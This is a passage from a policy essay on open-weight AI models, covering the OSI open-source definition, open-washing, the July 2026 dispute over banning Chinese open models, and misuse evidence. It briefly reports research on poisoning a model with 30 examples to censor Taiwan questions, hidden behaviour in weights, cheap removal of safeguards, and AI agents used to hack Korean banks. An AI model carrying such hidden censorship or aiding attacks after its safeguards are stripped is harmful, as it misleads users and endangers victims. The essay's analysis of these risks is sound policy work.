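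Checkpoints help with that last problem. A university that distrusted the later stages of Olmo's training could start from the checkpoint saved after the first stage, repeat the rest and compare the results. Those later stages took Ai2 about eleven and a half days and cost at most about $565,000, assuming the same price per processor. Only one university has to do this for everyone to benefit. Nobody outside Meta could do the same for Llama 4, because they lack the data. Full openness therefore makes hidden training riskier for a developer, though it can't guarantee that anyone will notice it.

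### The argument over "open source"

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which has maintained the definition of open-source software since the late 1990s, published a definition of open-source AI on 28 October 2024, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025). It requires open-source AI to give users much the same four freedoms that the GNU Project's definition requires of free software.

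To make these freedoms possible, the developer has to publish the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and what the Open Source Initiative calls data information. Data information means enough detail about the training data for "a skilled person" to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data and say where others can get whatever is public or for sale, but doesn't have to release the data itself.

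At least 20 organisations endorsed the definition, including Mozilla and the Linux company Suse, according to *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024). Many free-software advocates were angry. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kuhn (2024) wrote that the official meaning of the term now differed significantly from what most of them believed. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software, was an early critic, and FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) reports that he had not changed his mind a year later. The objection is easy to understand by comparison with software, where nobody would accept a detailed description of source code in place of the code.

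The initiative replied, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data. All Things Open adds that developers might have to break copyright law to comply, and that nobody could make an open-source model from private medical records. A hospital can't publish the patient files it trains a model on, but it can still help others by describing them well enough for another hospital to build a similar model from its own patients' files.

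The definition is more useful for rebuilding a model than for catching a dishonest developer. Naseh and colleagues needed only 30 examples to make a small model censor questions about Taiwan. A developer could omit that few examples from its description of the training data, and readers would have nothing to check the description against. Kuhn and Perens therefore have the better argument for people who worry about hidden control.

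### How common open-washing is

Most developers don't meet even the initiative's weaker standard. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition requires. Apertus was presumably not among them, since Mozilla elsewhere praises the Swiss for releasing everything. Mozilla's finding is about missing information, and withholding data isn't open-washing if the developer honestly calls its model open-weight.

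The European Open Source AI Index, produced by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse's research group, checks each model on 14 points, including its data, code, documentation and licence. The index's *Llama 4* entry, from September 2025, credits Meta with an adequate model card, a short document describing the model. But people had to accept the licence and give Meta a large amount of personal information before they could inspect the weights. Meta published code for running the model but not for training it. It described the original training data in two sentences, which mentioned public posts on Facebook and Instagram and people's conversations with its assistant. It said only that the data for later fine-tuning was of high quality.

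Zuckerberg called Llama open source in the title of his 2024 letter. In its FAQ entry on whether Llama is open source, Meta now calls the terms a "bespoke commercial license". That is more accurate, and Meta thereby concedes most of the critics' complaints. The open-source label can be worth money, since the EU's AI Act excuses some developers from paperwork if they publish under a free and open-source licence.

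Licences are the easiest part of openness to get right. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* reports that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's survey carried a licence the initiative had approved for software. Open licences are less common among less popular models. *Open Source AI Discovery* found that 28 percent of the models in its sample used the Apache or MIT licence, while 58 percent had no known licence. Someone who builds a business on a model without a licence may have no legal right to use it, even if it circulates freely.

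### What full openness leaves out

Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (For Business)*, argued that even the most open AI would not change who holds power. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, is not an opponent of free software. The three writers accepted that openness lets outsiders examine, reuse and build on a model. But hardly anyone except a few large companies can train a large model from scratch or serve it to millions of people, and publishing a model's files does not change that. Even non-commercial projects usually have to rent computing power from those companies.

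Everyone who builds on a base model inherits what Widder and colleagues call its developer's editorial decisions, such as what data to include. The developer also gets free work from outside programmers, sets the standards they follow and may win exemptions from regulation by pointing to its openness. Widder and colleagues call full openness necessary for a level playing field but not sufficient.

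Much of what has happened since supports them. The Open Source Initiative reports that about 200 models, or 0.01 percent of those on Hugging Face, account for nearly half of all downloads, so a few developers' decisions affect many users. Ai2's experience is also discouraging. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Microsoft hired Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and Hanna Hajishirzi, who led the Olmo project. GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Ai2's main funder now favours practical uses of AI over building open models. The funder said Ai2's mission had not changed. In October Ai2 released new open software for training larger models, but Microsoft had already hired some of the people best able to use it.

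Apertus is a partial exception. The Swiss team trained it on a public machine without renting from a technology giant, although the processors came from Nvidia. But the project uses a significant share of Switzerland's public computing for AI, and the head of its user community told Swissinfo that people disagree about whether it should.

Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, agrees that open models have not broken up the industry's oligopoly. Atkinson, who was a lawyer at Ai2 until January 2025, also objects that non-profit developers of open models use copyrighted work much as companies do, and that openness doesn't excuse it. The Swiss team's care with its data is one answer to this, though that care may have made Apertus weaker.

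Widder and colleagues wrote before DeepSeek's R1, and they underrated how much competition releasing weights alone could create. Mozilla reports that on 3 August 2026 DeepSeek overtook Google, which had led for 51 weeks, as the developer receiving the most requests on OpenRouter. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use, and DeepSeek is itself a well-funded company, so this is better evidence that customers can leave Google than that power has spread to the public.

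Defenders of partial openness can reasonably say that most users only need to be able to leave a vendor. The Open Source Initiative, which has every reason to insist on full openness, accepts that weights alone let people adopt AI without depending on a particular vendor. The officials in Ticino don't need a supercomputer to keep migrants' files from an American company. Widder and colleagues make a strong case that open models won't make citizens and corporations equals, but that case gives little reason to doubt that the models can provide a private translation tool that nobody can switch off.

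### The minimum for each claim

For the capture claim to hold, citizens need to have already downloaded the weights and own a machine that can run them. The licence hardly matters to someone prepared to defy a government, but an organisation that obeys the law needs a licence the developer can't easily end. Users also need access to the training data if they suspect that the government they fear was involved in the training. Olmo or Apertus would then be a safer choice than a stronger model with secret data. A simpler precaution is to keep models from two rival countries and compare their answers, since their governments are unlikely to want to hide the same things.

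The monopoly claim requires a good, recent model under a licence that lets competitors change it, host it and sell it. Meta's 700-million-user clause does little harm here, because it mostly restrains companies that are already very large. The old ban on training other models with Llama's output was worse, because it hindered challengers. Customers can threaten to leave a closed provider without seeing an open model's training data. But if the open model's developer stops publishing, a successor will need the data, the code and a lot of money to continue from the same point.

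The matching claim requires all of this and comparable compute, which no developer can include in a download. Publishing the data and code may help the better-equipped side more. A ministry with 4,096 suitable processors could retrain Apertus to its own specification in about three months, while a reporter with one would need about a thousand years, even if the processor had enough memory.

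## The July 2026 dispute over banning open-weight models

Moonshot AI put Kimi K3 on sale on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish its weights eleven days later. During those eleven days, US officials threatened to sanction Chinese AI companies, and much of the American technology industry signed a letter against restricting open weights. Most of the debate was about competition and China, but people also argued over whether misuse of open weights cancels the protection they give citizens.

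### From Kimi K3 to the threat of sanctions

K3 was close enough to the best American models to alarm Washington. On 20 July Axios reported that officials were considering measures such as procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, without necessarily banning them (*The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI*, 2026). Within days Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were an option (Uren, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, 2026).

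Their main complaint was therefore theft. If Moonshot did copy American models, Anthropic and OpenAI would have had the same grievance even if K3 had stayed closed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, and the researcher Nathan Lambert both doubted that distillation could explain how good K3 was. Other officials were looking at the danger. On 23 July, four days before anyone could download K3, the American and British testing institutes published a first assessment of its hacking abilities (NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)).

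### What the letter asks for, and who signed it

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July 2026, began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta and Palantir. OpenAI and Google joined over the weekend, and ComplexDiscovery counted 77 names by the following Tuesday. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reported 235 by 2 August. Willison took the letter as an attempt to prevent restrictions in the name of safety. Fear of such restrictions seemed reasonable after the order against Claude Fable 5.

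The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced AI without training a model or paying frontier-model prices. They want the government to give researchers more compute, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions". They defend distillation as a normal technique but accept that the law should deal with unlawful copying.

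The letter mostly promises control to "customers" and "organizations", who would keep their own data and avoid being locked into one provider. One sentence mentions giving Americans more control over the technology they rely on. The letter does not use the words "citizen", "privacy" or "surveillance", and it describes the US military as a satisfied user of open-source software.

The signatories state the monopoly claim well. They warn against leaving critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" and expect competition to lower prices. But they don't make the matching claim. They advise organisations to save frontier models for the hardest problems and use cheaper, specialised ones for everything else, which assumes that someone else will continue to own the frontier models.

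The letter supports the capture claim only indirectly. If the government followed its advice, people, including those who distrust the government, could keep downloading strong models. But the signatories never give this as a reason, even though a government order had taken Fable offline six weeks earlier. Perhaps they were being tactful, since companies rarely accuse officials of abusing power while asking them for a favour.

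Most of the signatories also make money when other people use open models. *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (James, 2026) reports that the first 25 included chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds, and that none sold access to a closed frontier model. Some later signatories depend directly on Chinese models. DoorDash uses Kimi, and SpaceX had bought the maker of Cursor, a coding tool whose Composer 2 model was built on Kimi. Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI have less obvious commercial motives.

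OpenAI's signature is harder to interpret. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies had been warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that OpenAI wanted a "national framework" for them but had not explained how it would work. OpenAI gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model.

### Anthropic's position

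Anthropic did not sign. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei answered on 27 July, in a statement published by Anthropic, that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

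Amodei's greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than America's and use it for conquest or repression. The government could do this whether or not it published the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trained in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not help prevent these attacks either, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

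He proposed three other measures: keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He thinks the testing would have to be global and that China might agree to some of it because a biological attack would threaten China too.

All three would also help Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow companies that undercut its prices. The effect of the third depends on how the tests treat safeguards. A closed model can pass because filters on the developer's servers block dangerous requests. A careful tester would have to judge an open model by how it behaves with its safeguards removed, so a strict enough standard would in effect ban the strongest open models. That might be the right result if the models were dangerous, but Anthropic would gain either way.

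There is also decent evidence that Amodei is sincere. He had set out the same fears six months earlier, before K3 existed, and he rejected a measure that he admitted would have shielded American AI companies from competition. Uren repeats a claim from an Axios source close to the administration that leading labs or their allies lobby for a ban every few months. The source was anonymous and didn't identify any lab, so the claim is weak evidence against Anthropic in particular.

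### What Washington decided

By late November the government had not banned anything. The testing framework that the White House gave the leading companies on 4 August excluded American open-weight models, according to American media reports cited in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, though officials might later include an open model that made a large advance. The exclusion favored open developers but was odd as a safety policy, because a company can't withdraw an open-weight model after release as it can a closed one.

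At the end of August the White House was still considering a ban on Chinese open models, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach*. By mid-October the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese developers to its Entity List, which restricts American companies' dealings with listed foreign firms, over the distillation allegations (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). On 20 November Reuters reported that officials had discussed a milder measure, which would make companies such as Airbnb state on their websites that they use Chinese models, in the hope of embarrassing them into stopping (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, carried by AsiaOne, 2026).

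The same day, the Republican chairs of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China compared Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the committees' twelve recommendations include building American open-weight models and barring Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

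The investigators found that American companies used these models heavily. Airbnb's customised versions of Qwen handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash thought replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI ran overwhelmingly on American models.

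The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a company that already has a model's weights, and paid nothing for them, is in a stronger position than one waiting for spare parts for Huawei equipment. If Moonshot closed tomorrow, DoorDash's copy of Kimi would keep working. The committees also accept that running a model in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. However, DoorDash still depends on somebody to supply the next version, and nobody can rule out hidden behaviour in the weights.

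The chairs support open weights as long as they are American, for much the same reasons the White House gave in 2025. They also recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components inside a product. This would help a hospital find out what it had bought, and would help any later government work out where to enforce a ban.

### The misuse case

People who worry about misuse argue that releasing a model's weights is permanent and that developers can't see what anyone does with them afterward. The House investigators reported that someone could also strip the built-in safeguards from Zhipu's newest model for a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of policy in several countries, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly.

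When NTIA studied these risks in 2024, it had little evidence of serious harm, except for sexual images. There is now much more evidence about hacking. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on software flaws about as well as Mythos Preview, a model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result the firm had recorded for an open model, though the best closed models still did better.

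Real attacks followed within weeks. From late September, hackers broke into at least seven South Korean financial institutions and exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people, including some customers' incomes and borrowing histories (Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). Demand deposits at the five largest banks fell by about 20 trillion won, or 3 percent, in 11 days, according to Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, though some of the drop may be normal after the end of a quarter.

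The evidence from South Korea is more mixed than the House chairs suggest when they call it an early warning about Chinese open models. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike found the attacker had used the open models DeepSeek and GLM-5.3, the closed model Grok 4.6, and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code. Under NTIA's marginal-risk test, only the harm that closed products could not have done counts against open weights, and nobody has shown how much that was. Still, a closed provider that notices an attack can shut the attacker's account, whereas nobody can cut off a copy of GLM-5.3 on the attacker's own machine.

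Amodei's worry about biology is the most serious part of the case and has the least public evidence behind it. He suspects that a sufficiently capable model could help someone weaponise a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years even if everything went well. He cites no test in his statement that shows this. In 2025 OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss dangerous, and the model still fell short of the level the company classes as high risk. But models have improved a lot since then, and a developer who misjudged a model's risk could not take the weights back after releasing them.

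### What defenders get

The signatories of the July letter reply that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models with comparable abilities. Their best example is the Hugging Face breach, in which closed models carried out the intrusion and the safeguards on other closed models hindered the investigators. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) likewise argues that the guardrails on closed models can be a security problem. Written in August, it also objected that people citing national security threats offered little or no evidence, an objection that was fairer before GLM-5.3 and the attacks in South Korea.

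South Korea offers some unexpected support for the defenders' argument. The authorities there are considering relaxing the rules that separate banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use AI to defend themselves. A bank under those rules can't easily send its logs to ChatGPT, but it could run an open model on its internal network.

Attackers and defenders with the same tools don't necessarily get equal results, though. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quoted a researcher who said in June that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI for large-scale attacks. That is reassuring for now, but many defenders lack the skill too, and being able to download GLM-5.3 doesn't make a town council with one overworked technician safe.

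It also matters who gets a model first. If defenders with a strong closed model repair 15 percent of the remaining serious flaws in important software each month, they will have repaired 62 percent after six months (1 − 0.85^6). If an equally strong open model comes out after two months, they will have repaired only 28 percent by then. Barry measured a lag close to six months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, so defenders have been getting valuable time to make repairs. Advocates who want open models to catch up completely are asking for a change that would eliminate that time.

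A six-month head start helps much less in biology, where developing, manufacturing and distributing a vaccine to everyone might take years. Mark Zuckerberg argued in the Wall Street Journal that a balance of power is the foundation of safety, but even he exempted biological threats, as David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute pointed out in Open Forum's *Balance of terror*. Wroe compares the general argument to the gun lobby's faith in good guys with guns, and fears a period of "carnage" before any balance is reached.

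The premise that greater independence is worth the harm is therefore more plausible for some abilities than for others. It is easy to accept for translation, document search and ordinary programming, where the benefits are large and the harm is minor. It is still defensible for hacking, but has become harder to defend since September. It would be false for a model that could really help someone start a pandemic, because no plausible gain in independence is worth that. Advocates also seldom mention the unfairness to people like the Korean bank customers whose incomes leaked, who were harmed by a freedom that mostly benefits others.

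### What a disaster would do to openness

A disaster could also lead to the controls that advocates fear. The Commerce Department took Fable offline because of a reported jailbreak with no known victims. If an open model helped somebody kill thousands of people, the government would be under enormous pressure to act. It could not recall the model, so it would have to restrict what it could still control, such as the next release, the hosting companies and the sale of powerful processors. Hotz's fear that officials will confiscate graphics processors seems far-fetched today but would be much less so after such an attack.

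Advocates of public encryption in the 1990s never faced a catastrophe that everyone blamed on PGP. Advocates of open weights can't count on the same luck, so even those who care only about liberty have a reason to want developers to test models carefully and withhold the few most dangerous ones.

Someone who expects a crackdown anyway could draw the opposite conclusion and publish as much as possible beforehand, since citizens would keep those copies. This is consistent with the capture claim, but it makes the disaster more likely, and the copies would become outdated while the restrictions stayed in force.

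### Ball's prediction of state-provided AI

Ball, who advised the White House on AI before joining OpenAI, objected to open weights on other grounds in a widely shared response to K3. He called them "inherently decelerationist", arguing that they discourage companies from investing in frontier models. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, he thought a world dominated by them would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure.

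A lab that spends $2 billion on training and makes $10 on every million tokens has to sell 200 trillion tokens to recover its money. If competition from free open-weight models cut that margin to 50 cents, the lab would have to sell 4,000 trillion. At some point private investors would stop funding new models, and anyone who still wanted better ones would ask the government to pay. Open weights would then have helped bring about the state control of AI that some of their supporters hope to prevent.

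The center replied that both of Ball's claims misunderstand how markets create value. Linux partly supports this reply, since companies that earned their money elsewhere paid for much of its development. Closed labs have also been able to charge for new abilities during the months before open models catch up. Ball's prediction would come true only if that lead disappeared and no company that sold chips, cloud services or advertising wanted to pay for training.

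Keeping AI private doesn't prevent state involvement either, as the Pentagon's agreements with eight AI companies show. Citizens could also keep any weights that a public body published, though they would have no source of new ones if the state were the only supplier and stopped publishing. Ball's objection is therefore a good argument about the supply premise, though "communism" is a strong word for it. His employer sells closed models, but it would be unfair to dismiss him for that, because his doubts about distillation did not suit its interests.

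### Truthout's complaint about both camps

Four days after the letter on open weights, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. In the Truthout essay *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, Scott (2026) argued that the two letters are more compatible than they seem, because the open-weights letter would spread AI through every workplace and public office while *Pacing the Frontier* would leave a small circle of companies to define the dangers and help write the rules. Google, Meta and OpenAI signed the first letter, and employees of all three signed the second.

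Scott points out that Nvidia, which leads the market for AI chips, and the three largest cloud companies all signed the letter on open weights. A person who downloads a company's model has no say in how the company makes it, or in the treatment of the workers, many of them in poorer countries, who label its data. Police forces and immigration agencies can connect the same model to records that nobody else has. This is the argument of Widder and colleagues with three more years of evidence, and it is strong against the matching claim. It also shows the limits of the letter's version of the monopoly claim, since competition among models can leave the chip market largely unchanged.

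It is less effective against the capture claim. A tenants' group benefits from being able to keep running its model after the government objects, even if Nvidia made the processor. Scott wants the public to have power over AI and a right to refuse it, but the public would presumably exercise much of that power through the government. The same essay accuses the Trump administration of using public purchasing to present its own politics as neutral truth. Citizens who believe that would have even more reason to keep their own copy of a model.

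### Whether a ban could work

*Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026), published by Lawfare in November, examines what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could carry it out. By then, officials and legislators had raised several measures, which would have quite different effects on people who already have a model.

| Measure | Position in late 2026 | Effect on people who already have the weights |
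|---|---|---|
| Companies must disclose that they use Chinese models | Officials have discussed it | Businesses risk embarrassment; private users notice nothing |
| No Chinese models in federal contract work or sensitive infrastructure | The House chairs recommend it | Contractors and utilities must find a replacement |
| Entity List | Zhipu is on it | The file still runs, but dealings with the developer become risky |
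| No American business may use Chinese models | The White House considered it | Law-abiding firms must stop; criminals need not |

Zhipu is on the Entity List, yet Hugging Face, an American company, used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 in July to investigate a break-in. The U.S. government has trouble keeping track of its own use of Chinese models. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

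A ban would be hard to enforce because, as the House investigators admit, a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and put it into other products. Airbnb and DoorDash paid the Chinese developers nothing, so there are no payments to trace. It is also unclear what would count as a Chinese model. Thomson Reuters says it has substantially retrained the Qwen model it uses, and Prime Intellect built its American open model INTELLECT-3 on a Zhipu model.

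Uren, also writing for Lawfare, opposed an outright ban because Chinese open models were cheap, could run on a company's own hardware and had proved useful in security work. But he expected the supply of these models to end, because Washington wanted to punish the alleged theft of American technology and Beijing would not tolerate for long that anyone could download a model that was good at hacking.

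A ban could fail to stop misuse, as these doubts suggest, and still take K3 away from most of its lawful users. Someone with a rack of Mac Studios could ignore the law and keep running the model, but a newspaper or a union would have to obey it, and almost everyone else would need to rent a machine from a company that would obey it too.
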